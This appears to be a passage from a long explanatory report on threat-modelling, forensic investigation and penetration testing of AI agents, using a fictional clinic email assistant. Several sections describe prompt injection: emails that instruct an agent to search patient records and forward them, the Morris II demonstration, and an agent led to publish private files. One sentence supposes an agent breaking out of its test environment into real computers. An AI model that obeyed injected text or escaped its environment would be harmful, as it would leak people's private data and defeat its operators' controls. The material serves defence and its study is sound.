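# Use-case analysis, forensic investigation and penetration testing of AI systems

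## The three methods and the kind of evidence each gives

An AI system is a model together with its instructions, data sources, tools, permissions and surrounding software. It can leak private records, send messages nobody asked for or damage other computers, with or without interference from an attacker. Security specialists use three methods to find out where this can happen. In a use-case analysis, they study who uses the system, for what and with which permissions, to work out what could go wrong. In a forensic investigation, they reconstruct a past incident from preserved evidence. In a penetration test, they attack the system, with the owner's permission and within an agreed scope.

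Security testing predates today's AI systems. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes how to test ordinary computers and networks. Digital forensics also has standards for handling evidence. Both are harder to apply to language models, because a model's behaviour can vary from run to run and anyone who can get text into its input may be able to steer it.

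### A clinic's email assistant

In this example, a fictional clinic runs an AI system on its shared email address. Patients write to ask whether a test result has arrived, outside laboratories send reports, and the system answers what it can.

Its model is a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, and the clinic rents it from an outside provider. The clinic's developer gave the model standing instructions to answer routine questions, look up any documents it needs to answer them, and never give one patient's records to another person. The model receives text from incoming mail and its attachments, and from a store of patient documents. It has one tool that searches the store and another that sends messages. The search covers every patient, the sending tool accepts any address, and no staff member approves a message before it is sent. Ordinary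 software fetches the mail, assembles the text for the model, carries out the tool calls and writes a log.

In a normal run, a patient emails a question about a blood test. The software gives the model the standing instructions followed by the email. The model outputs a request to search for that patient's results, and the software runs the search and appends what it finds. The model then outputs a reply and a request to send it. The assistant is an AI agent because it completes its task by taking several actions with tools. The record of one run (inputs, reasoning text, tool calls and results) is called its trace.

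Each of these parts gives an attacker somewhere to start, a general risk that the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom warn about in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). One of their examples of excessive permission is an email assistant with write access to any inbox, which is close to what the clinic has built. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, so a system that handles medical records without supervision goes against their advice.

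The mailbox is the easiest way in, because anyone who knows the address can put text before the model. Documents are a slower route, since a search today may retrieve a letter that an outsider supplied last year. A stolen staff password gives an attacker access from inside, and a third-party component might do the same. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and inherits all the privileges of the agent that uses it. Outside the clinic, someone could also have tampered with the data the provider used to train the model.

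Some of these weaknesses have little to do with AI. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024) offers a workable rule that a vulnerability is specific to AI only if it would not exist without the AI. By that rule, the stolen password is an ordinary software vulnerability. But attackers can use either kind, so an examination limited to the model would miss half of the routes just listed.

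### Why an email can act as an instruction

The weakness most specific to language models is prompt injection, in which text makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. Suppose an email to the clinic asks about opening hours and also tells the assistant to look up somebody's records and forward them. The model may follow that instruction, even though the clinic's developer meant emails only as material for it to process.

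Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, give the standard formal description. The model's input is a context C = (s, u, d), where s is the developer's standing instructions, u the user's message and d the outside data, such as retrieved documents and tool results. The attacker writes a text x and gets it into u (direct injection) or d (indirect injection), choosing x to maximize the probability that the model's response fulfils the attacker's aim against the rules in s or the intent of u. The clinic's incoming mail belongs to d, so the attack in the example is indirect. The attack also differs from a jailbreak, which targets the model's safety training to obtain content the model would otherwise refuse. Forwarding a document is normal work for this assistant, and only the clinic's rules forbid it here.

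Model developers rank these inputs. In the ranking that Damianakis and Psounis compiled from vendors' documents, the developer's instructions rank above the user's, and retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority. This ranking is hard to enforce because the model receives all the text as one sequence, with labels marking the source of each part. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the style of a text can outweigh its label. They trained small classifiers on models' internal activations, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied the classifiers to injected text, the output still matched the role that the text imitated. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeeded) rose from 2%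 where this role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

Engineers met the same underlying problem in the old telephone network, which carried voices and control signals on one channel. Callers could whistle commands into it until a redesign separated the two, as Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts. Databases had the same flaw. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a database command, and programmers solved this by setting the command's structure before inserting the user's text. That solution doesn't work for prompt injection, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell command from content and natural language has no such grammar. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post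 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix that may never come.

Can one prove that it never will? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try. Take a model's internal representation of some piece of text, equally likely to come from a trusted or an untrusted source. The lowest error rate that any classifier could reach in telling the source is

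P = ½ (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if trusted and untrusted text produce identical distributions of representations and 1 if the distributions never overlap. Perfect recognition therefore requires no overlap whatever. For single words there is always overlap, since "the" has the same starting representation in an instruction and in an email. Deeper in the model, where context has changed the representations, the preprint assumes overlap and does not prove it, and I would put most of the doubt there. A second step of the argument is that finite training cannot certify correct behaviour over the endless ways of encoding the same content. Even if both steps hold, the theorem only rules out a guarantee. It does not tell a clinic whether a given attack works once in ten tries or once in a million.

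The theorem also does not apply to designs that take the decision away from the model, and this exception matters more in practice. The clinic could add a rule to its mail software that lets a patient's documents go only to the address in that patient's record. An injected email might still spoil the wording of a reply, but the rule would work even if the model misread the email. David C goes further and recommends that a model handling a stranger's text have no more privileges than the stranger. Applied literally, this would stop the clinic's assistant from using the patient search whenever it opens an outside email, which would remove much of the reason for having the assistant.

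Researchers have already demonstrated the attack on this kind of system. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* (2026) describes Morris II, a demonstration in which an email carried a malicious prompt into the document store of an AI email assistant. The assistant then wrote further emails containing both the prompt and sensitive information.

### Vulnerability, threat, near miss and incident

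A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or an accident could trigger, causing harm. The clinic's assistant has one because it combines access to outside mail, a search over all patients and a sending tool without limits. This vulnerability exists even when no mail arrives. A threat is anything that might act on it, such as a blackmailer who wants medical records or two patients with the same name whose files the assistant confuses.

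An incident is an event in which an AI system caused, or helped cause, harm or a breach of security. If the assistant sends a patient's test results to a stranger, that is an incident even if the stranger never opens the message. In a near miss, events move towards harm but something stops them. For example, the assistant tries to send the results to the stranger, but the mail server rejects the message because the address is misspelt.

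The OECD's policy paper *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "AI incident" for actual harms and uses "AI hazard" for potential dangers. Its list of harms, as quoted by beSpacific, covers injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of certain legal obligations, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Disclosed medical records would probably count as a breach of legal obligations. A break-in that exposed nothing of consequence might not count, although any security team would treat it as an incident. Reporting systems also differ on this point, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) includes the degree to which a risk has materialised among the seven dimensions of its framework. Counts of "AI incidents" from two sources may therefore cover different kinds of events.

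### An argument, a reconstruction and a demonstration

Suppose the clinic's manager fears that an outsider's email could get a patient's file sent to a stranger. In a use-case analysis, the analyst would argue that this could happen because outsiders can write to the mailbox, the model processes what they write, the search covers every patient, the sending tool accepts any address, and nothing in between stops the file from being sent. The analyst can make this argument before the clinic has built anything, and anyone can check its premises against the design. But the conclusion fails if the description of the system leaves out something relevant, such as a mail server that blocks unknown recipients. The analysis also misses any danger that nobody thought of, and the written report won't show that it is missing. Finally, the argument doesn't establish how often the leak would happen.

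A forensic investigator needs an event that has already happened. If a file did reach a stranger last Tuesday, the investigator collects the email, the trace and the mail server's records, and tries to establish what caused what. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, describe such work as post-incident, evidentiary and access-constrained, meaning that it comes after the harm, its findings must survive a challenge in court or before a regulator, and the investigator rarely has access to the whole system. They insist that investigators keep open the possibility that there was no attack and the system produced a harmful result while working as built. A sound reconstruction can show that the file was sent because of an injected email, or because two patients shared a name, but its findings apply only to that incident.

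In a forensic investigation of an AI system, the investigator examines the system itself. The term "AI forensics" causes confusion because in much of the literature, as Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out, it means using AI to help investigate ordinary crime, for instance by sorting the contents of a seized computer.

Penetration testing provides evidence by demonstration. With the clinic's agreement, the tester sends hostile emails to a copy of the system filled with fictitious patients and checks whether a file comes out. If one does, the test proves that the attack is possible against that configuration, which argument alone cannot do. A failed test is much weaker evidence that the attack is impossible. If an attack works on average once in fifty tries and each try is independent, there is a 36% chance that fifty tries will all fail (0.98 to the power of 50). This is why the security organisation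 OWASP's *AI security testing* tells testers to report how often an attack reproduces instead of a single pass or fail.

### Penetration tests and other kinds of testing

Red teaming is broader than penetration testing. Red-teamers may look for any harmful behaviour, such as an assistant giving a patient dangerous medical advice, while penetration testers look for security breaches. OWASP uses "pentesting" inconsistently, in one place reserving it for conventional software and in another applying it to the reasoning and tools of AI agents. The broader usage suits the clinic, since its data can leak through the model or through a badly configured server.

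An automated vulnerability scan lists suspected weaknesses that somebody still has to confirm, as eSecurity Planet's *Penetration Testing vs Vulnerability Scanning Comparison* explains. A penetration tester tries to exploit those weaknesses. A scan of the clinic's servers might flag an outdated mail program without helping to show whether an email can redirect the assistant.

Benchmark scoring runs a model through a fixed set of test cases and produces a score that makes models easy to compare. The score is weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who adapts. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human red-teamers routinely reached attack success rates of 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. This may be partly because benchmarks underrepresent some of the methods attackers prefer. Damianakis and Psounis classified thousands of attacks from public datasets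 and found that contestants in an open injection competition favoured methods that the usual benchmarks undersample.

The term "AI penetration testing" can cause confusion because it also refers to capability tests, which measure how well an AI system can attack *other* computers. A good score on these tests doesn't show how well the clinic's assistant withstands hostile email. Capability tests matter to the security of AI systems mainly when they go wrong. If an agent leaves its practice environment and breaks into real computers, investigators must reconstruct the incident as they would any other.

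### Three levels of access

What an investigator or tester can establish depends on what they can access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access for investigators, and the same levels apply to testers.

| Access | What the examiner can obtain | Typical holder in the clinic example |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The model's internals: its weights (the numbers that training produced), training data and training configuration | The model's provider |
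| Grey-box | The deployment's records and settings: instructions, document store, traces, logs, permissions | The clinic |
| Black-box | Inputs, outputs and other behaviour visible from outside | A regulator, or an outsider with an email account |

The level of access depends only on what the examiner has, so the regulator moves from black-box to grey-box access when the clinic hands over its logs. In practice, access is often patchier than this, and an examiner may have logs but no instructions, or weights but no training data.

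Dehghantanha and Homayoun argue that confidence falls from white-box to black-box access. In their invented example of a financial assistant, the provider traces the harm to corrupted training examples with high confidence, while the firm using the assistant reaches medium confidence and the regulator low. The outcome is also invented, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet evaluated their workflow on a body of real investigations. The ranking also depends on the cause. If the clinic's file had gone astray because of an injected email, the best evidence would be the email and the trace, both held by the clinic. Without those two records, the provider might still not know what happened after inspecting every weight in the model.

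## How a use-case analysis is carried out

Analysts can carry out a use-case analysis from a design alone. They state what the system is for, list the people and permissions involved, and draw how data moves. They then write down what people should and shouldn't be able to do with the system, rank the bad outcomes, and give each one a safeguard and a test. Security engineers call much of this work threat modelling. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) uses that term for dangers that usually involve a deliberate adversary, but a use-case analysis also covers accidents.

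### Purpose, people and permissions

The clinic might write that its assistant answers patients' routine questions about appointments, test results and documents by email. It also has to write down what the assistant is not for. Patients will still send emails about chest pain, so someone has to decide what happens to them. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems*, a guide to threat modelling for AI, advises teams to describe the system as it really operates, because design documents are simplified. If receptionists have begun forwarding phone messages to the mailbox, the analysis should include that use even though nobody planned it.

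The list of people starts with users, who here are patients, laboratories and staff, and then adds everyone else the system can affect, including patients who have never emailed the clinic but whose documents are in the store. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) use such a list to identify dangers by writing down what each person values and then naming the corresponding loss. Their example is an AI agent that resolves calendar conflicts and emails the people concerned. One loss is a leak of private information, because the user values privacy, and another is a late notice, because the other attendees value timely news.

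The lists in a use-case analysis get long quickly. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) analysed an app that recommends hiking trails. With a language model's help, they found 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 conditions that could lead to those losses. They then merged similar conditions, which reduced the number of conditions to 50.

The analysis needs to describe attackers more fully than ordinary users. McDermott and Fox (1999), in *Using Abuse Case Models for Security Requirements Analysis*, record each attacker's resources, skills and long-term objectives, and count free time as a resource. The clinic might list a blackmailer with technical skill, and a patient's former partner who has none but knows the patient's date of birth and can keep trying all weekend. A receptionist who looks up a neighbour's file would appear both as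 an ordinary user and in a separate malicious role. McDermott and Fox deliberately keep the two roles apart, and note that some customers are sensitive about insider threats.

The analysts next identify the assets, which are the things worth protecting, and the permissions that give access to them. The clinic's assets include the patient documents, its standing instructions and its patients' trust in what the assistant tells them. Microsoft thinks teams often under-protect this trust because it is abstract. The analysts then check whether each permission goes beyond what the system's purpose requires. To reply about test results, the assistant needs only one patient's documents and that patient's address, but the clinic's tools let it access every patient's documents and send messages to any address. Both excess permissions count as findings even before the analysts consider possible attacks.

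### Data flows and trust boundaries

The analysts then draw a data-flow diagram. In *Threat Modeling*, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues describe the version that Microsoft's engineers used. It shows processes (running programs), data stores, data flows, and "interactors", which are the people and outside systems at the edges. Dotted lines mark the trust boundaries, where data or commands pass from a less trusted source to a more trusted part of the system.

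One of their rules of thumb is that data never comes from nowhere or disappears, so every store needs someone who writes to it and someone who reads it. In their example of a sales database, the first draft of the diagram showed a store with no readers because the customer had never mentioned them. Applying the rule to the clinic shows that outside laboratories, as well as staff, write to the document store, so it also holds text from strangers. It also shows that nobody reads the log. Because the clinic rents its model, every email and retrieved document goes to the provider's computers.

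The path that matters most for the clinic is this one:

outside email → mail software → model → patient search → model → sending tool → any address

The clinic needs trust boundaries in front of the search and the sending tool, as well as at the point where mail enters, which is the only place on this path where analysts might draw one on a conventional diagram. The email is still a stranger's text after it crosses that first boundary, and the model may follow instructions in it, so the search request and the outgoing message are also suspect. Software also joins instructions, emails and documents into one text for the model, and Microsoft treats this step as a security boundary in its own right. It rates every place where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default.

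Hernan and colleagues call trust boundaries perhaps the most subjective part of the diagram. Two competent analysts could draw the clinic's boundaries differently and then find different dangers.

### Use cases and misuse cases

A use case describes one complete interaction between a system and the people or machines outside it. For the clinic, one use case would be the blood-test enquiry, from the patient's email to the assistant's reply. Software developers were already writing use cases when McDermott and Fox adapted them to security. They wanted a method that developers without security training could understand, since many of those developers found formal security models too hard.

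An "abuse case" is a complete interaction that results in harm to the system, someone who interacts with it, or another stakeholder. An attacker who obtains a secret key, for example, has not completed an abuse case until they use the key to reveal a message. Sindre and Opdahl, in *Capturing Security Requirements through Misuse Cases*, developed nearly the same idea under the name "misuse case", which they define as a function that the system should not allow. They write the ordinary use cases first, reasoning that a system can be misused only if it has functions to use.

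The clinic's most serious misuse case looks like this in a shortened version of their template:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Obtain another patient's results by email |
| Misuser | Anyone who knows the clinic's address; needs no account |
| Course of events | An email contains an instruction to find a patient's results and forward them; the assistant runs the search and sends the results |
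| Preconditions | The search covers every patient; the sending tool accepts any address |
| Worst outcome | The outsider collects many patients' records and the clinic never notices |
| Wanted guarantee | Patient documents go only to an address in that patient's record |

The preconditions are a good place to look for safeguards, because the misuse fails if one of them stops being true. The last field states what the clinic wants but not how to achieve it, which Sindre and Opdahl regard as a design decision that analysts shouldn't make this early. Sindre and Opdahl also link each misuse case to the ordinary functions it relies on. This one relies on searching and sending, as the normal use case does, so the clinic can restrict those functions but can't simply remove them.

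McDermott and Fox add that a case should describe the smallest abuse of privilege that achieves the harm, and then the range of greater abuses that would also achieve it. A thief with a stolen staff password could take the same records, but an ordinary email is enough. If the analysts recorded only the password theft, the clinic might conclude that stronger passwords would solve the problem.

### Prompting for misuse cases with STRIDE, HAZOP and STPA

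Hernan and colleagues warn that if analysts only brainstorm, their list depends on what they happen to remember that day. Several techniques give them a fixed set of prompts to work through instead. STRIDE comes from software security, while HAZOP and STPA come from safety engineering. The clinic can apply all three to a single action, sending a message.

STRIDE is an acronym for six types of threat. Microsoft has had documented threat-modelling methods since 1999, according to Shostack (2008), in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, and the version he describes applies STRIDE to each element of the data-flow diagram. All six types apply to a process such as the sending tool:

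- **Spoofing** is pretending to be someone else. An outsider writes from a new address, claims to be a patient and asks for results.
- **Tampering** is changing data without authorisation. Injected text alters the advice in a reply to a patient.
- **Repudiation** is denying an action. A patient asks for a document at a new address and later denies having asked.
- **Information disclosure** is a leak to someone without permission. One patient's results go to another person.
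- **Denial of service** is overloading or crashing the system. A flood of emails stops all replies.
- **Elevation of privilege** is gaining permissions one shouldn't have. An outsider who could never open the patient search gets the assistant to use it for them.

Prompt injection doesn't have its own letter. Attackers can use it to carry out several of these threats, and the last one describes it best.

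A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) is a team exercise that engineers developed in the 1970s for the process industries, and IEC's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) is an international standard for it. The team divides the system into nodes, each with an operational function, and lists each node's attributes. It then combines the attributes with guide words such as "no", "more", "part of", "other than" and "early" to identify possible deviations from the intended design. Here the system is meant to send one complete reply to the patient who asked, once the result is ready for release. Applying "no" to the message, the team might identify an urgent email that gets no answer. Applying "other than" to the recipient could lead them to a reply sent to a different patient with the same name, and applying "part of" to the content could lead them to a reply that leaves out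 the page with the abnormal value.

The number of combinations grows fast, with eight guide words and three attributes giving 24 prompts for this one action. *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (2016) lists this growth as a weakness of HAZOP, along with the lack of a systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field. More important for the clinic, HAZOP assumes that problems arise only from deviations from the intended design, as *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) points out. A team can therefore overlook harm that the design itself causes.

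The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), in which analysts first list the losses and the hazards, which are conditions that may lead to a loss. They then draw the system as controllers that issue commands and receive feedback. At the clinic, the model issues the command "send". The clinic's staff are supposed to control the model, but they receive no feedback because nobody reads the log.

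Next, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) groups these into four types: a hazard arises because the controller doesn't give a command, because the controller gives it, because the command comes too early, too late or out of order, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. The last type hardly applies to a single email, though it would apply to a series of reminders. Finally, the analysts ask why each unsafe action might happen. The assistant might send results to the wrong person because of an injected instruction, or because two patients share a name and the search returned the wrong one.

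The table below lists some misuse cases for sending a message and the prompt that leads to each. A determined analyst could connect almost any prompt to almost any case, so a dash means only that the technique doesn't lead directly to that case.

| Misuse case | STRIDE | HAZOP | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results go to the wrong person | Information disclosure | Other than | Sending causes a hazard |
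| An urgent email gets no reply | Denial of service, if someone overloads the system | No | Not sending causes a hazard |
| A patient reads a grave result before a doctor has reviewed it | – | Early | Too early or out of order |
| An impostor asks for a patient's results | Spoofing (STRIDE only) | – | – |
| A patient denies having asked for a document | Repudiation (STRIDE only) | – | – |
| A reply omits the abnormal value | – | Part of (HAZOP only) | – |
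| A correct reply reaches an address that the patient shares with a relative | – | – | Sending causes a hazard (STPA only) |

The two cases that only STRIDE produces involve a person who lies, which is rarely a concern in the chemical plants HAZOP was designed for. The shared-address case is harder to find. The assistant has sent the right document to the right patient at the right time, so a HAZOP team would see no deviation. In STRIDE, the patient is an interactor, and Hernan and colleagues check interactors only for spoofing and repudiation. STPA leads analysts to this case because they start with the loss of privacy and then ask when a correct command could cause it.

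If the clinic had time for only two techniques, STRIDE and STPA would be the better pair for this action. Hong and colleagues use a longer STPA checklist that includes "incorrect" as a way for a control action to fail, so it would also catch the reply with the missing value. One action of an invented system can't show whether the pair would work as well elsewhere. That would require studies of how such analyses perform in practice.

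### Open-ended uses, unspecified behaviour and combined permissions

The techniques above all predate language models, and they are harder to apply to AI systems, partly because the list of uses has no natural end. An online form that accepts a date of birth and a reference number has a handful of uses, but patients can write anything to a mailbox. They will ask the assistant whether to double a dose, write on behalf of a parent, or write in a language that the model handles badly. Microsoft's guide covers accidental misuse of this sort, such as treating an output as expert judgement or assuming that a safeguard exists. The usual remedy is to narrow the system's purpose. Doshi and colleagues restrict their method to agents built for one task because they find it difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose agent.

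Another difficulty is that nobody has written down what the model should do in each situation. Testers can compare conventional software with its specification. Kroll and Berzins (2022), in *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report for the US Navy, explain that a machine-learning system gets its specification only implicitly, from the training data and the training objective, and ask what one could then verify the system against. The clinic's standing instructions allow "routine questions" but leave it unclear whether a question about a slightly raised cholesterol value is routine. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from an intention, which is hard when nobody has stated it.

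As a partial solution, Kroll and Berzins propose setting bounds and showing that any behaviour within them is safe. They caution that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate. Even so, this is more promising than trying to specify every reply. The clinic can list a few things that must never happen, whatever the model writes, even though it can't list every good answer to a question about cholesterol.

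Permissions can also combine into a danger that none of them poses alone. The clinic's assistant reads mail from strangers, has access to private documents, and can send messages out. Suppose the clinic removes one of these:

- Without mail from strangers (and without their letters in the document store), an outsider has no way to give the assistant instructions.
- Without the private documents, an outsider can still give instructions but has no patient records to steal.
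- Without the ability to send, the assistant might retrieve the wrong file, but this route would not carry it out of the clinic.

Separate reviews could easily approve all three, because clinics need to receive mail, staff need to search records, and sending a message is harmless in itself. Hernan and colleagues admit this weakness in STRIDE. They can't show that individually safe components remain safe together, and they say that threats often appear only when engineers join systems into larger ones. Agents make this worse because the model chooses the order in which it uses its tools. Doshi and colleagues cite a real case on the code-hosting site GitHub, in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents.

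An agent can leak private data without an attacker. In Doshi and colleagues' calendar example, the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent correctly moves the meeting, but its email to the user's colleagues reveals the appointment. Removing untrusted input would not have prevented this. Analysts therefore have to trace every path from private data to an outgoing message, including paths that involve no untrusted input.

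### Ranking the cases and assigning safeguards

An analysis usually produces more misuse cases than anyone can address at once. The traditional way to rank them combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Microsoft objects that multiplying the two is falsely reassuring in systems with very many users, because a one-in-a-million event can happen thousands of times a day. The company recommends ranking them by impact and using likelihood only to choose the response. Rare but severe failures may go to human review, and frequent ones need automatic controls.

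The objection is weaker for accidents at a single clinic. If the clinic receives 200 emails a day, a one-in-a-million error will occur on average once in 5,000 days, or almost 14 years. A supplier that sold the same assistant to 1,000 such clinics would see the error every five days on average. The average is misleading for attacks at any scale, because an attacker deliberately creates the conditions that trigger a flaw. Hernan and colleagues make this argument about flaws with a one-in-a-billion chance of occurring randomly. So the clinic can reasonably use frequency to rank its accidents, but it should rank attacks mainly by the harm they would do and the privileges they require. The theft of records by email therefore belongs at the top of the list, because it could expose every patient and requires no privileges. The unanswered urgent email belongs there too, because a patient could die.

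Safeguards can take several forms. Doshi and colleagues sort the agent's actions into those that software always blocks, those it requires, those it permits without asking, and those that need a person's confirmation. They insist that something outside the agent must enforce these rules, by checking each tool call before it runs. For the clinic, this makes it possible to state the earlier rule about addresses exactly. Let D be the set of patients whose documents the model has received during the current run, and let A(p) be the addresses on file for patient p. The software permits a message to address r only if

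r ∈ A(p) for every p in D.

If the model has seen no patient documents, D is empty and the model can tell anyone the opening hours. Once it has retrieved a patient's results, it can write only to that patient. The rule stops injected forwarding, and it also stops mix-ups between two patients with the same name, provided that they don't share an address. It doesn't require judging what the message contains, which is useful because a model can paraphrase a document beyond recognition. The drawback is that a daughter who writes from her own address about her father's results gets no details until the clinic adds her address to his record. The rule also doesn't help with the shared mailbox, where the address is correct.

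Doshi and colleagues tested rules of this type on a formal model of their calendar agent, using a program that searches all sequences of steps up to a fixed length. The program quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found none when they were applied. Harmless sequences, such as rescheduling a meeting, still worked under the rules. This is good evidence that the rules are consistent and sufficient for the modelled agent, but weaker evidence about real software, where the labels that mark data as private may be missing or wrong. The researchers also had not yet built the component that would enforce the rules.

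Human approval is often a poor safeguard, though it is the most tempting one. Doshi and colleagues note that people who must confirm too many actions stop paying attention, and Kroll and Berzins write that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective, partly because their skills deteriorate. STPA handles this well because analysts treat a new safeguard as another controller and repeat the analysis on it. When Hong and colleagues did so for the trail app, they found that no procedure ensured that anyone looked at their monitoring dashboard. A receptionist who approves the clinic's outgoing messages needs the same scrutiny, because she might not notice a wrong surname on the 150th message of the day.

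Each case then gets a test, which the clinic should write down before it knows how the system performs:

| Misuse case | Safeguard | Test |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider obtains results by email | The address rule, enforced outside the model | Send hostile emails to a copy with fictitious patients; no results may reach an address that isn't on file |
| An urgent email gets no reply | Software alerts a nurse to any email still unanswered after a set time | Send urgent emails at night and in several languages; measure how long the nurse takes to respond |
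| A patient reads a grave result too early | The search returns only results that a doctor has released | Ask for an unreleased result in many different wordings |
| A reply omits the abnormal value, or a relative reads it | The email contains only a notice; the patient logs in to read the whole document | Check sent messages for any clinical content |
| A patient denies having asked for a document | The log links each message to the email that prompted it | Pick sent messages at random and trace them back |

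The nurse's alert fails if the assistant sends a useless answer to an urgent email, because the email then counts as answered. This is a new misuse case and goes on the list.

### The EU AI Act and the NIST framework

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires something close to this procedure for high-risk AI systems. Providers must run a risk management process throughout the system's life. They must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system for its intended purpose, and evaluate the risks that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". They must then adopt measures against these risks and test the system.

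The Act defines both terms in Article 3. The intended purpose is the use that the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use, as stated in the instructions, the sales material and the technical documentation. A provider therefore can't advertise an assistant for medical advice and then exclude that use in the small print. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Emailing the assistant about chest pain clearly fits this definition. It is less obvious whether a deliberate attack does, but Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised people to exploit their vulnerabilities.

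As of October 2026, the duties in Article 9 do not yet apply. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment and emergency patient triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as many medical devices. The clinic's assistant would probably fall into neither group while it answers routine questions. That could change if the clinic began using it to decide which patients need urgent care. The clinic might then also become the system's "provider" under the Act, because it had the system built and runs it under its own name.

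The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, and Map corresponds most closely to a use-case analysis. Under Map, an organisation documents the system's intended purposes and setting, its capabilities and limits, the risks from each component (including third-party software and data), and the likely effects on individuals, groups and society. Measure and Manage then cover the testing and treatment of those risks.

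NIST expects an organisation that has finished Map to know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The clinic could then decide to build a smaller assistant that only answers questions about opening hours and how to book, because it wouldn't need patient search.

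## What use-case analyses find and what they miss

Researchers can measure how much a use-case analysis misses by giving several teams the same system and marking their lists of threats against an answer key. Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen did this for STRIDE in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*. They had 57 final-year master's students in computer science analyse a digital newspaper publishing system that contained no AI.

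In the first two years of the study, 41 students worked in ten teams. They had three lectures on the method, about 50 pages of documentation, a four-hour lab session and roughly ten days to finish at home. Each team worked through a published catalogue of threats. Two experts decided which entries applied to the system, about 60 for each team, and then marked the reports independently.

The teams found an average of 1.8 correct threats per hour spent looking. Writing them up took just as long, which halved the rate. On average, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, but the team found only 36% of those that applied. In the third year, 16 other students analysed a version of the system with login and access controls. They found 0.5 correct threats per hour. On average, 76% of the threats they reported were correct, and they found 31% of those that applied.

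Teams varied widely around these averages. The best team found 53 threats and missed 2, while the weakest found 8 and missed 52. A typical team found about a quarter of the threats. Teams that spent more hours did not find more, and the students seemed unaware of how much they had missed. Teams that rated the search for threats as harder tended to find more of them (a rank correlation of 0.81), so the clinic's manager shouldn't be reassured if the analysts report that the exercise went smoothly.

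In the two categories with the most misses, Scandariato and colleagues looked for threats that the teams regularly forgot, and found none. The teams seemed overwhelmed by the number of possibilities. The lack of a pattern in the misses is a good reason to have two teams work separately and combine their lists. If each team found 36% of the threats independently of the other, together they would find 59% (1 − 0.64²). Teams with the same training probably find more of the same threats than this assumes, so 59% is optimistic.

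Professionals might do better than these students, although the students had more training than most practitioners at Microsoft, who according to Shostack had two hours at most. A more serious problem for AI systems is that the answer key came from the same catalogue the students used, so a threat missing from the catalogue could not count as overlooked. On a new kind of system, where the catalogue has gaps, the real share of threats found could be well below a third.

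The exercise still improved the students' work. In the third year, the teams wrote security requirements for logins and access before and after using STRIDE. Beforehand, every team assumed that users would somehow prove their identity. Afterwards, they asked for hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of login attempts. There was no comparison group, so a second look without STRIDE might have produced some of the same improvements.

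The choice of STRIDE variant seems to matter little. Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, compared teams that examined each element of the diagram with teams that examined each interaction. They found no significant difference in productivity or precision, according to *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (2024).

### Threat modelling on an AI system that reads email

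In *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tried three newer methods designed with AI in mind on a real system much like the clinic's. A small company uses it to read customers' emails and PDF attachments and to write market reports, with language models doing part of the work. The researchers applied each method themselves and compared the results with OWASP's list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. One risk didn't apply to this system, and the table shows which of the other nine each method brought up.

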